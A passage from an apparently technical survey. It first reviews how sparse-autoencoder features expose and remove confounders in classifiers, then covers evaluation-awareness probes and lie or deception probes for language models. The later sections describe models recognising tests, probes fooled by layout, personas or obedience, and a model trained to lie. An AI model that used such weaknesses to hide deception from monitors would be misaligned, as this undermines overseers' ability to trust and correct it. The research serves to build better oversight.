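| 20 keywords | 90.1% | 86.8% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| SHIFT | 72.8% | 43.7% | 77.1% | 67.9% |
| SHIFT, then retraining | 94.2% | 92.4% | 96.0% | 90.3% |
| CircuitLasso | 77.5% | 50.5% | 81.5% | 69.8% |
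| CircuitLasso, then retraining | 95.1% | 92.9% | 96.9% | 91.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 95.1% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 90.5% |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as SHIFT, or slightly better, and took roughly an eighth of the computing time. On these larger models, ablation alone improved profession accuracy only slightly with either method. SHIFT brought gender accuracy on the 2B model down to 51.6%, so the classifier's predictions no longer tracked gender, but more than a quarter of its profession predictions were still wrong. Retraining fixed this, which means the representation still contained the profession but the old weights no longer suited it. A small gain after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the wrong features were removed.

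The keyword method also did very well. It gives the classifier only a biography's similarity to each of 20 words, such as "hospital" and "tenure". On the 9B model, it matched CircuitLasso's worst-group accuracy without anyone looking for a confounder. Describing the target in a few words may be easier than finding everything that isn't the target, at least for a target as easy to describe as a profession.

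Yin and colleagues picked out the gender-related features by hand. This is easier than the task in SHIFT, because they knew which confounder to look for.

### A score for removal

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) turned SHIFT into an automatic test in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) then made it part of *SAEBench*, a set of eight measures for comparing sparse autoencoders. The score is

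S = (A_ablated − A_base) / (A_oracle − A_base)

where A_base is the biased classifier's accuracy on the target, A_ablated is its accuracy after ablation, and A_oracle is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the target. All three come from balanced test data. In the experiment by Marks and colleagues, SHIFT without retraining would score

(88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 26.6 / 31.1 ≈ 0.86

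The neurons would score 0.44. A score of 0 means that ablation didn't help, and a negative score means that it did harm.

The benchmark uses four pairs of professions, with gender as the second property, and four pairs of product categories from Amazon reviews, with sentiment as the second property. In its standard form, it trains a probe to predict the confounder from labels, then gives each feature the score

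I = (d · w)(ā₁ − ā₀)

Here d is the feature's direction, w is the probe's weight vector, and ā₁ and ā₀ are the feature's average activations on texts with and without the confounder. If d · w is 0.5 and a feature averages 2.0 on biographies of women and 0.2 on biographies of men, it scores 0.9. The test ablates the features with the largest absolute scores. The main results ablate 20 features.

Selecting features this way requires labels for the confounder, so the test measures removal more than discovery. A high score means that the dictionary has a small set of features for gender that are separate from those for profession, but not that someone who had never thought of gender would have found them.

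The 2024 paper also has a version closer to discovery, which takes the features that matter most to the biased classifier and uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet to pick out those unrelated to the target. Across autoencoders, scores with and without this filter had a correlation of 0.81, so the filter hardly changes which autoencoders look best. That doesn't show that it picks the right features, however. Its agreement with human ratings, measured by Cohen's κ (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.58 for profession and 0.44 for gender. It tended to miss real connections, and missing a connection to profession can lead to ablating a useful feature. The prompt also listed the concepts to rate, including gender, so the language model didn't have to propose the confounder itself.

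#### Bigger dictionaries

When Karvonen and colleagues increased the dictionary size from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, removal scores fell for most types of autoencoder. They suspect that larger dictionaries split a concept into many narrow features, so ablating 20 of them removes less of it. Ablating more features didn't generally solve the problem.

A related problem is *feature absorption*, in which a general feature fails to activate on some of the cases it should cover because a more specific feature activates instead. A feature for female names might be inactive on "Mary" because another feature responds to "Mary" alone. An analyst would still see the general feature labelled "female names", but ablating it would leave "Mary" in place. The Matryoshka autoencoder learns broad and narrow features together, and its removal scores generally improved with size.

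#### Planting a confounder does not guarantee reliance

A classifier doesn't always rely on gender, even when gender and profession are perfectly aligned in training. In the 2024 experiments, classifiers on Pythia-70M relied mostly on gender, but those on Gemma 2 relied mostly on profession. Karvonen and colleagues therefore had to swap the roles for Gemma 2, removing profession to improve gender classification. Training settings also affected how much the classifier learned about gender. With large batches, the classifier on Gemma 2 had a gender accuracy below 55%.

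Yin and colleagues got the opposite result with Gemma 2 2B, where the original classifier's accuracy was 79.5% for gender and 69.6% for profession. An experimenter therefore has to confirm that each trained classifier relies on the planted property before counting a failure to find that property as a miss.

### Text as a confounder of cause and effect

Other experiments study confounders in the stricter causal sense. For example, the subject of a news article may affect both whether people read it on a phone and how often they share it. To estimate how the device affects sharing, an analyst has to adjust for the subject, even if nobody has recorded it.

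Zhong, Keith and Field (2026) tested whether dictionary features can do this in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment*. They took 18,331 posts from internet newsgroups and simulated a treatment T and an outcome Y for each:

T ~ Bernoulli(σ(α + βU))

Y = 2T + γU + noise

In one case, U is 1 for posts about computers and 0 for all others, α is 0, β is 2 and γ is 0.5. A post about computers then has an 88% chance of treatment, compared with 50% for other posts. The true effect of treatment is 2. Simply comparing treated with untreated posts overestimates it by 0.153, because a larger share of the treated posts is about computers.

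The method sees the texts, treatments and outcomes, but not U. It trains a small autoencoder with 128 features on embeddings of the posts, then selects features in a loop:

1. Fit a sparse logistic regression that predicts the treatment from the features, starting with a penalty strong enough to exclude all of them.
2. On held-out posts, compare a model that uses only the selected features with one that uses all 128.
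3. If the full model is significantly better, weaken the penalty to admit more features and repeat. Otherwise, stop.

A likelihood-ratio test compares the two models. Its statistic is twice the difference between their log-likelihoods. With 100 features left out, the statistic would have to exceed about 124 to be significant at the 5% level.

The selected features then go into one of two estimators. Matching compares treated and untreated posts that have the same features at roughly the same strength, and discards posts without a match. Double machine learning fits one model of the treatment and one of the outcome, and combines them to correct the estimate. The table gives averages over 100 simulations. Coverage is the share of confidence intervals that contained the true effect, which should be about 95% for 95% intervals.

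| Computer posts | Estimator | Bias | Coverage | Treated posts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | | 0.153 | 0% | |
| Topic model | Matching | 0.115 | 0% | 2.2% |
| All dictionary features | Matching | 0.036 | 91% | 0.3% |
| Selected dictionary features | Matching | 0.031 | 65% | 15.3% |
| Topic model | Double machine learning | 0.066 | 0% | |
| Embeddings | Double machine learning | 0.187 | 0% | |
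| All dictionary features | Double machine learning | 0.048 | 0% | |
| Selected dictionary features | Double machine learning | 0.060 | 0% | |

Dictionary features gave the least bias with both estimators, while adjusting for the raw embeddings was worse than not adjusting. Matching on all the features gave 91% coverage, but it kept only about 30 treated posts out of more than 9,000, and an estimate from so few posts has a wide interval that easily includes the true effect. Selection kept about 50 times as many posts, but its intervals missed the true effect in a third of the simulations.

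The results were more mixed on 62,007 European Union laws, each of which could have several of five subject labels. Without adjustment, the bias was 0.286. Matching reduced it to 0.034 with the topic model, 0.034 with all dictionary features and 0.031 with the selected ones. The dictionary features had better coverage (91% to 92%, compared with 59% for the topic model), but matching on them kept less than 1% of the treated laws, while matching on the topic model kept 21%. With double machine learning, the bias stayed above 0.13 for every method. Zhong, Keith and Field suspect that some combinations of subjects had too few treated or untreated laws to compare.

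One strength of the experiment as a test of discovery is that the simulated treatment depends on the text only through U, so any feature that reliably predicts the treatment must be related to the planted confounder. Consistent with this, when computers and religion were both confounders, the features selected most often included one automatically described as Bible references and another as PC hardware standards. But the list of selected features was unstable. Across ten of these simulations, its length ranged from 22 to 109 out of 128 features, perhaps because many features carried the same information.

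With the same design, researchers don't have to decide which predictive features belong to the target concept, which is the hardest part of checking a classifier. The simulated treatment has no target concept, so every genuine predictor of it is a confounder.

### Removing a confounder that is already known

Suppose the search has succeeded and somebody has labelled every text for the confounder. For linear classifiers, there is then an exact way to remove it. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that makes the covariance between a representation and a concept zero while changing the representation as little as possible. If the label z of each text is available, the edited representation is

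h′ = h − Σ_hz Σ_zz⁺ (z − E[z])

where Σ_hz is the covariance between h and z, and Σ_zz⁺ is the inverse of the variance of z (or a pseudoinverse if z has several parts). For a concept with two values, this amounts to making the two group averages equal. Suppose half the biographies are of women, and one coordinate averages 3 for women and 1 for men. The formula subtracts 1 from every woman's value and adds 1 to every man's, so both groups average 2.

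A second version learns a fixed transformation from labelled texts that also works on unlabelled ones:

h′ = h − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (h − μ)

Here μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the representation, and Σ^(−1/2) rescales it so that all directions vary equally and independently. P keeps only the part that covaries with the concept. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that erasing a two-valued concept this way removes at most one direction. Afterwards, under the usual convex loss functions, no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower average loss than one that ignores the text.

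Despite this guarantee, a nonlinear classifier may still recover the concept, and even a linear score can remain informative when measured by AUROC. For example, if three women score 0, 0 and 3 and three men each score 1, both groups average 1, but a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man only a third of the time.

LEACE has a bigger problem with data like the training biographies in SHIFT, where every professor is male and every nurse is female. Making the averages for men and women equal also makes the averages for professors and nurses equal, so a linear classifier could then learn nothing about profession from those biographies. LEACE needs some male nurses or female professors to tell the two properties apart, whereas SHIFT relies on a person's judgement of what each feature means. SPLINCE, a later method that *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyses, preserves the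 covariance between the representation and the task label, but it can't do so when the label and the confounder are identical.

#### Birds and backgrounds

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) found in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* that a confounder can be difficult to remove even when it is fully known. They used the Waterbirds pictures, in which the background usually matches the type of bird. They knew the background of every picture and which pixels showed the bird. They kept the image network fixed and trained only a linear classifier on its representation.

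They first ranked the network's neurons by how much each responded to the bird rather than the background, and kept the top 100. With the ResNet-50 network, this raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%, only a third of the way to the 82.9% averaged by classifiers trained on pictures with balanced backgrounds. With DINOv2, it didn't help, probably because each neuron responded to both bird and background.

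They had more success with a linear autoencoder that divided the representation into three parts, for the bird type, the background and everything else. A classifier that used only the bird part reached 78.7%, and keeping just the 20 directions in which that part varied most raised this to 81.7%. The information could therefore be separated, though not by deleting neurons. The autoencoder needed the background labels, and its training data repeated the rare pictures until all four combinations of bird and background were equally common. Labelling and balancing the data in this way would not be possible for a confounder that nobody had identified.

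*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that networks trained on Waterbirds learn the relevant features of the birds almost as well as networks trained without the correlation, so the difficulty doesn't seem to be a failure to learn those features.

Removal can also go too far. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023), classifiers trained after LEACE or either of two similar methods did much worse on common combinations, such as landbirds on land, than on rare ones. After one of these methods, a classifier treated water in the background as evidence of a landbird, so it still relied on the background, but in the opposite direction. Testing only the originally rare combinations would have missed this.

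### Pronouns, topics and style

Most of the evidence that dictionary features can expose a confounder in a text classifier comes from one property, gender in biographies. English biographies reveal gender in nearly every sentence, through "he", "she" and first names. Comparing word frequencies between nurses' and professors' biographies would put "she" and "her" near the top of the list of differences, making the problem obvious. The comparisons by Marks and colleagues and Yin and colleagues don't include a classifier trained with those words masked, so they don't show what dictionary features add for a confounder this visible.

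Sentiment in product reviews also shows in word choice, and the confounders in the causal simulations are topics by design. One of the features selected for the European Union laws responded to an exact title phrase about import values for fruit and vegetables, which a text search could have found. Zhong, Keith and Field expect dictionary features to capture style as well, but leave tests of syntax and other kinds of confounder to future work.

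Style is probably harder to handle. Sparse autoencoders are better suited to properties that most texts lack than to properties that every text has, and formality may be spread over hundreds of weakly active features, none with a description that mentions it. Ablating 20 or even 55 features might then remove only a small part of it. Judging relevance would also be harder. Almost anyone would agree that a pronoun has nothing to do with being a nurse, but two people checking a toxicity classifier might reasonably disagree about whether blunt, informal phrasing is part of toxicity.

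If a feature represents an abstract property, such as obedience to an instruction, an annotator who sees only the words that activate it might read every example and still not guess what they have in common.

Experimenters could use the same design with style as the planted confounder. *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* already provides suitable contrasts between formal and casual language, although it measured how much classifiers relied on them rather than whether anyone could discover them. For a fair test, the people or language models judging the features shouldn't know which property was planted, and some data sets should have no planted confounder, so that false alarms count against the method.

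## Controlled tests of probes for lying and for being evaluated

Probes on language models can have confounders that are much harder to spot than gender in a biography. A probe may be responding to the layout of a prompt, or to whether the model is obeying an instruction. Researchers check for this by building disambiguating examples, which separate the suspected confounder from the property the probe is meant to detect.

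### Tests in the layout of a chat, chats in the layout of a test

Developers who test a language model before release assume that it will behave the same way in ordinary use, which may not hold if the model can recognise a test. Several research groups have therefore trained linear probes to distinguish a model's activations on test prompts from those on ordinary requests. They treat a successful probe as evidence of *evaluation awareness*, meaning that the model represents that it is being tested. But their test prompts usually come from benchmarks and their ordinary requests from chat logs, so the two also differ in layout. For example, benchmark questions often have lettered options, which few people type into a chatbot.

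Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated context from layout with a *crossed design*, which includes all four combinations of the two properties' values. The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the ordinary requests came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. For the other two combinations, Devbunova had a language model rewrite chat requests as benchmark questions, and took the opening turns of dialogues from MuTual, a benchmark of conversational reasoning.

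One probe was trained only on the benchmark questions and the unaltered chat requests, as in earlier studies. Another was trained on all four groups. Both used activations from Llama 3.1 8B.

| Prompts | Context | Layout | Marked "evaluation", usual training | Marked "evaluation", all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | Benchmark | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| MuTual opening turns | Evaluation | Free-form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
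| Chat requests | Ordinary use | Free-form | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests, rewritten | Ordinary use | Benchmark | 94.5% | 7.2% |

With the usual training, the probe marked none of the chat requests as evaluation, but it marked 94.5% of them once they were put into benchmark layout. Rewriting them in a formal academic tone without the layout had almost no effect. Devbunova had also matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and chat requests, so the probe seems to rely on layout rather than tone or length. The first rewrites understated this effect because some contained a suggested answer, which real benchmark questions lack. The probe marked only 55% to 70% of the multiple-choice ones as evaluation, and 94–95% after Devbunova removed the answers.

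It is less clear that the probe was wrong about the rewritten requests. Their labels record where they came from, but ordinary users hardly ever send questions with four lettered options, so a model could sensibly guess that such a prompt is a test. The experiment shows that the probe responds to layout, but does not settle how much a good detector of evaluation should.

### Whether the repaired probe recognises its sources

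Training on all four groups cut the false alarms to 7.2%, and Devbunova concludes that the probe then learned the underlying concept. A probe that simply recognised the source datasets would explain the results equally well. The crossed design separated layout from context, but every evaluation prompt still came from MMLU, ARC, GSM8K or MuTual, and every ordinary request came from ShareGPT. The test can't rule out this simpler explanation because its prompts are a held-out fifth of the same collections.

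The MuTual result makes source recognition more plausible. The probe received only the first turn of each dialogue, which gives little sign of belonging to a test, yet it classified every one as evaluation. It could have learned the style of MuTual's dialogues, or their length, since they are shorter than the ShareGPT requests and Devbunova did not match the lengths.

Devbunova also ran both probes on 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for safety testing. Neither probe classified any of them as evaluation. A probe that had learned to recognise four benchmarks would probably miss two others. An accurate probe might also miss them if the model represents plainly worded harmful requests as real. Training the probes on some benchmarks and chat logs and testing them on different ones would help distinguish these explanations.

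Another study has the same problem in its test data. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained probes on 16 pairs of short prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. This kept benchmark layout out of the training data. On six models, the probes separated benchmark prompts from chat requests with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But all the benchmark prompts in the test came from one dataset and all the chat requests from another, so any difference between the two datasets could have helped the probes separate them.

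Heidari and colleagues have better evidence from an intervention. When they pushed the activations towards the "evaluator" side of the probe's direction, several models wrote more about being tested. Without the intervention, the probe's score barely predicted which responses would mention a test, with a rank correlation below 0.19 in every model. But such mentions were rare, which limits how strong the correlation could be.

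### One capability or several

Llama 3.1 is itself misled by layout when asked directly whether a conversation is a test. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models whether conversations came from a test or from real use. The highest AUROC was 0.714, and only 0.622 on Devbunova's crossed prompts, where Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491, about chance. In benchmark layout, it scored above 0.9 on evaluation prompts but near zero on ordinary requests.

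So the model could not tell context from layout, but a probe on its activations did so almost perfectly. Either the model represents the context without using it in its answers, or the probe detected something else, such as the source.

Nayan and colleagues favour the view that the representation is real. They trained a probe on 400 questions from a test of situational awareness, half evaluation and half deployment, and applied it to paraphrases of held-out questions. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even where the paraphrases cut one model's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. But a paraphrase keeps the subject of the question. The evaluation prompts here are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the deployment prompts are real user requests, so the probe could easily be separating them by subject.

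Larger models may depend less on layout. In *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, Singh and Chaudhary (2026) asked six small models to classify prompts and explain their answers. Below 5 billion parameters, over 90% of the stated reasons concerned formatting or artificial-looking details. Near 12 billion, the share fell to about 60%, and most of the other reasons involved recalling a benchmark or working out the prompt's purpose. Singh and Chaudhary acknowledge that a model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones, but the trend is a reason not to generalise from a single 8-billion-parameter model.

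Nayan and colleagues also compared six measures of evaluation awareness across their models, including the direct judgements, the score on the crossed prompts and probe performance. Only one of the 15 pairs of measures was significantly correlated: models that were better at spotting tests changed their response to harmful requests less when the framing changed (ρ = −0.79). How well a model spotted tests in ordinary conversations was almost unrelated to how well it did so on the crossed prompts (ρ = −0.18) or to its probe score (ρ = −0.11). They conclude that "evaluation awareness" covers at least three weakly related things: an internal signal, a model's ability to spot tests (which mostly follows format), and how easily rewording disrupts that ability.

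Weak correlations can also come from poor measurements. Most models were close to chance on the crossed prompts, which leaves little real variation to correlate. A more serious problem is that the probe score depends on the wording of the prompts used to build the probe, as Noël (2026) showed on the same 400 questions in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. The usual method subtracts a model's average activation on prompts that suggest ordinary use from its average on prompts that announce a test. Noël wrote six versions of each framing and combined them into 36 pairs, keeping the task text identical. Three of these pairs shared the same evaluation framing and differed only in the wording for ordinary use. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, their correlations between probe score and the logarithm of model size were +0.94, −0.02 and −0.82.

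Only 0.8% of the variance in the score came from differences between the models. Noël also found that surface form alone largely separates the 400 questions, and that a direction with no information about evaluation reproduced a substantial part of the published scores. If a probe score depends so little on the model, its lack of correlation with other measures is weak evidence that the probe and those measures capture different capabilities.

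Wording matters just as much for deception probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, layers, facts and choices of token. The choice of system prompt pair, one honest and one deceptive, explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, while the choice of layer explained only 2.7%. Training with the standard pair gave an AUROC of 0.374 on a test in which models contradict known facts under pressure. Training with a pair that mentioned pressure gave 0.697, but the researchers picked that pair after seeing the results.

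### True and false answers from the same persona

Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier lie detectors and probes for truth or deception in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*. They first asked three language models factual questions, such as whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged on a film set. Each response was given either as a normal assistant or as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen of the Star Trek universe. The models gave 8,916 responses in all. The researchers count a response as a lie if it contradicts what the normal assistant consistently says, even if the persona would believe it.

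Most of the earlier probes did well on these responses, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Llama 3.3. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", so a probe could score well by detecting the prompt. The researchers therefore put both the true and the false answer after the persona prompt. For example, the conspiracy theorist calls the landing a hoax in one response and a real event in the other.

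This change removes the prompt as a clue and also turns other suspects against the truth. In the voice of a conspiracy theorist, the true answer is the less likely text, contradicts the persona's beliefs and disobeys the instruction to play the part. To examine these suspects separately, von Klinski and colleagues built three more tests:

- *Likelihood.* The model sees a series of questions in which wrong answers earn points, with mostly wrong answers already filled in. By the last question, it gives the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one in every case.
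- *Persona belief.* The prompt says that a character called Nora privately believes 7 × 6 is 13, and that her reply may or may not agree with this. The answers to compare are 42 and 13.
- *Instruction compliance.* The prompt demands an answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the true answer is "(13)", which breaks the rule, and the false one is "[11]", which follows it.

In all three, a probe that tracks the suspected confounder instead of truth should score below 0.5. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. One of the eight earlier probes appears twice because the researchers also adapted it to conversations.

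| What the probe learned from | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same, in chat form | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Honest or dishonest instructions, regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Honest or untruthful instructions, principal components | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
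| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| The follow-up "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?", yes or no | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Are you being deceptive?", yes or no | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
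| New training data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When the researchers placed both answers after the normal assistant prompt, the "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.991, compared with 0.328 under the shared personas. One of the two answers was still one the model would not have given after that prompt, so this mismatch alone doesn't explain the lower scores under shared personas.

The earlier probes did worst on the compliance test. All but one scored below 0.4, many of them close to zero, so they consistently ranked the obedient false answer above the disobedient true one. This fits how developers train some of the probes, since lying and obedience are hard to separate when a model obeys an instruction to lie. But probes trained on plain true and false statements, with no instruction to lie, also failed. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models treat dishonesty as a kind of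 disobedience because their developers train them to be honest.

The compliance test poorly predicts which probes fail under shared personas. The probe trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt had the worst compliance score, 0.032, and the best shared-persona score of any earlier probe, 0.901. Across the nine rows for earlier probes, the rank correlation between the two scores is about −0.2. Inside the network, putting a number in the right brackets may have little in common with staying in character.

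#### The inverted probe

The "Are you being deceptive?" probe looks like an exception because it scores 0.956 on compliance. Its developers built it from that single question by subtracting the activations for "No" from those for "Yes". They chose the direction of the score based on results from their own data, and it is the opposite of what most people would expect.

On Llama 3.3 this choice seems to be wrong. The probe's AUROC was 0.196 on the original persona responses and exactly zero on persona belief, where it separated true from false answers perfectly but ranked them backwards. Reversing the scores changes an AUROC of a to 1 − a, so the reversed probe would have 0.804 on the original responses, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.044 on compliance, much like the other probes. The probe's original compliance score of 0.956 is therefore high only because its sign is reversed. The probe wasn't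 consistently inverted on other models. On Gemma 3 it scored 0.082 on compliance without any reversal, and on Gemma 4 it was close to chance on most tests.

### Training data that set truth against obedience

The new probe in the last row is also linear. Von Klinski and colleagues trained it on simple facts about cities, Spanish words and chemical symbols, in three equally weighted forms. In one form, the user asks for a fact and the reply is either true or false. Another form uses negated statements, such as "The city of Krasnodar is not in Russia".

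The remaining form supplies the cases that earlier training data lacked. A system prompt tells the model to always answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training data include both answers, with "Yes" labelled honest and "No" labelled deceptive. The model assigns the obedient answer a probability above 99%, so the honest answer in these examples is both disobedient and unlikely. If a false reply to a request for a fact counts as disobedience, a rule based on obedience would label about two thirds of the training data correctly, compared with all of it for a rule based on truth.

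Perfect scores on the compliance and likelihood tests are unsurprising after this training, as the researchers say themselves. The persona results are more informative because the probe never saw a persona in training. They also depend on more than the new examples. On Llama 3.3, the original truth probe scored 0.607 under shared personas. Taking the activations from the marker that ends the model's turn, instead of from the last word of the statement, raised this to 0.898. The forced answers then brought it to about 0.98. They mattered far more on Gemma 4, as the shared-persona scores show:

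| Probe | Llama 3.3 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements, in chat form | 0.885 | 0.668 | 0.215 |
| New training data | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.988 |
| Replies that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.901 | 0.934 | 0.955 |
| "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.325 | 0.116 | 0.916 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 0.595 | 0.171 |

The most reliable earlier probe was trained on replies that repeat or contradict the prompt. Its training data paired a true and a false reply with the same prompt, so the prompt alone could not predict the label. Its reliability fits the idea that separating truth from the prompt in training helps, but its training set was also by far the largest, with about 130,000 responses.

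The new probe does worst on fictional personas, with an AUROC of 0.693 for a wizard from the Harry Potter books on Gemma 3. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models are trained on so much text about fictional worlds that facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world.

### A probe that passed every test and still failed

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) introduced the "Did you lie?" probe in *Did you lie?*. They told a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it, and asked it which country a famous city is in. They then asked whether it had lied, and trained the probe on the activations at its yes-or-no reply. They discarded cases where an honest model falsely confessed, so every "yes" in the training data came from a model that had lied, while a "no" could come from an honest model or from one that denied its lie.

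On Gemma 4, this probe scored only 0.171 under shared personas, although it scored 0.990 on compliance and 1.000 on likelihood, on persona belief and on the persona responses with their original prompts. An auditor who had only those other four results would have had good reason to trust it. A score as far below chance as 0.171 means that the probe was tracking something systematically opposed to truth, and none of the three suspected confounders, at least in the form tested, accounts for it. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there are probably other confounders still to be identified.

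One untested guess is that the probe tracks whether an answer is sincere for the character who gives it. For example, a conspiracy theorist who believes the Moon landing was faked would be lying if he said it was real. The Nora test might miss this because it only describes a character's private belief and leaves the reply open, whereas the persona prompts make the model adopt the character. If so, the confounder is a stronger form of persona belief than the Nora test creates.

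A probe can also fail these tests and still do well in a new setting. On Gemma 4, the "Are you a helpful AI?" probe scored 0.257 on likelihood and 0.001 on persona belief, but 0.916 under shared personas. The test results therefore seem to be poor predictors of how a probe will do in a new setting.

### Sarcasm and rehearsed lines

Other researchers would label some of the same responses differently. In *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two published deception probes on harmless falsehoods and labelled all of these responses honest. The model was being sarcastic, playing a game in which only wrong answers count, or playing an actor rehearsing a student's excuse about a grandmother's surgery. One probe was trained on honest and dishonest instructions, and the other on role-play with a motive to deceive.

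Both probes marked between 87% and 100% of the sarcastic remarks, game answers and rehearsed lines as deceptive, but fewer than 36% of the responses in which the model paraphrased or translated somebody else's lie. The cutoff was the same throughout, so a badly chosen cutoff would not explain this difference. The probes seem to react to the model voicing a falsehood or playing a part, whether or not it is trying to mislead anyone.

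In the test with a medieval peasant, the probe trained on role-play marked 96% of the peasant's answers as deceptive, while the probe trained on instructions marked only 4%. Both probes did better with a visitor from another planet, but that may be because the visitor was often right. In the example Gupta and colleagues print, the visitor correctly names Russia as the largest country.

These results can't be combined directly with those of von Klinski and colleagues, because the two groups define deception differently. Gupta and colleagues require an attempt to mislead, so they count a wrong answer as honest in a game that calls for wrong answers. Von Klinski and colleagues count any departure from the assistant's normal beliefs as a lie, arguing that a false claim can harm users whatever the model's reason for making it. In their forced-answer training data, they even label a "No" as deceptive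 when the system prompt openly asked for it. A probe that worked perfectly by their definition would fail the game test completely. A detector that follows that definition should catch the falsehoods role-play produces, whereas Gupta and colleagues' definition makes role-play a confounder.

### Writing styles and failed lies

Researchers can also vary style deliberately to test whether a probe relies on it. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026) trained probes on answers that Gemma 3 gave under honest and deceptive system prompts. The probes scored at least 0.998 on similar data, but much worse when the prompt also asked for a style, such as a pirate's or a robot's. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the average score over eight styles was 0.485.

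Kumar then added answers in four of the styles to the training data and tested the probes on the other four. The average on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the largest. Probes trained at the same layers without any added styles already scored 0.916 and 0.921, so adding the styles raised the average by about 0.06. The earlier score of 0.485 is not a comparable baseline, because the first experiment on the largest model took activations from a different layer. Sarcasm remained the hardest style, at about 0.93 on both models.

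A more important result came from failed lies, where the model was told to lie but gave the correct answer anyway. This happened in 29% to 41% of the cases with a deceptive prompt, so examples that distinguish lying from being told to lie arose without anyone constructing them. A lie detector should treat these answers as honest. On the 27-billion-parameter model, however, the probe separated them from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 1.000 for successful lies, which shows that it had learned to detect the deceptive prompt.

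The style experiment does not fix that problem, because the label in every style still records the prompt. Kumar notes that the improved probes may just detect the prompt more robustly. The probes might still be useful for flagging a model operating under deceptive instructions, but not for judging whether a particular answer is a lie.

### When the correct answer is also the expected one

Truth probes can have the same ambiguity without any instruction to lie in their training data. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu studied a game in which the prompt gives a model a secret value, 0 or 1. The model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. With an ally, the true value and the answer the game prescribes are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be tracking either. With a rival, they are always opposite. The probe's AUROCs for the two properties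 on rival trials must therefore add up to one:

AUROC(prescribed answer) = 1 − AUROC(truth)

Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A truth probe fitted on allies then averaged 0.006 on rivals at the last layer, so it almost perfectly detected the prescribed answer. This low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth, because a probe fitted on allies and rivals together scored 1.000, which means the true value could still be read from the model.

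Jayabahu also gave each trial its own code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, to separate the answer from the symbol that expresses it. Without these codes, a probe could have succeeded by predicting the next character.

A probe fitted on ally trials doesn't necessarily track the prescribed answer. Two other models had learned to give rivals the same value every time, whatever the truth, and probes fitted on ally trials scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. In another experiment, two probes were both perfect on held-out ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986 for truth on the same rival trials, so the ally data could not have shown which one to trust.

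The perfect score after mixed training may partly reflect the amount of data, because the mixed probe had about twice as many training examples and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. The prompt also states the secret value, so the probe may be relying on information copied from the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to compare two quantities to work out the value. A mixed probe was then at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 only in later layers, which suggests that it was using the result of the comparison. However, the model lied to rivals only some of the time in this version, so the experiment did not repeat the main result.

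### Suspects that nobody has listed

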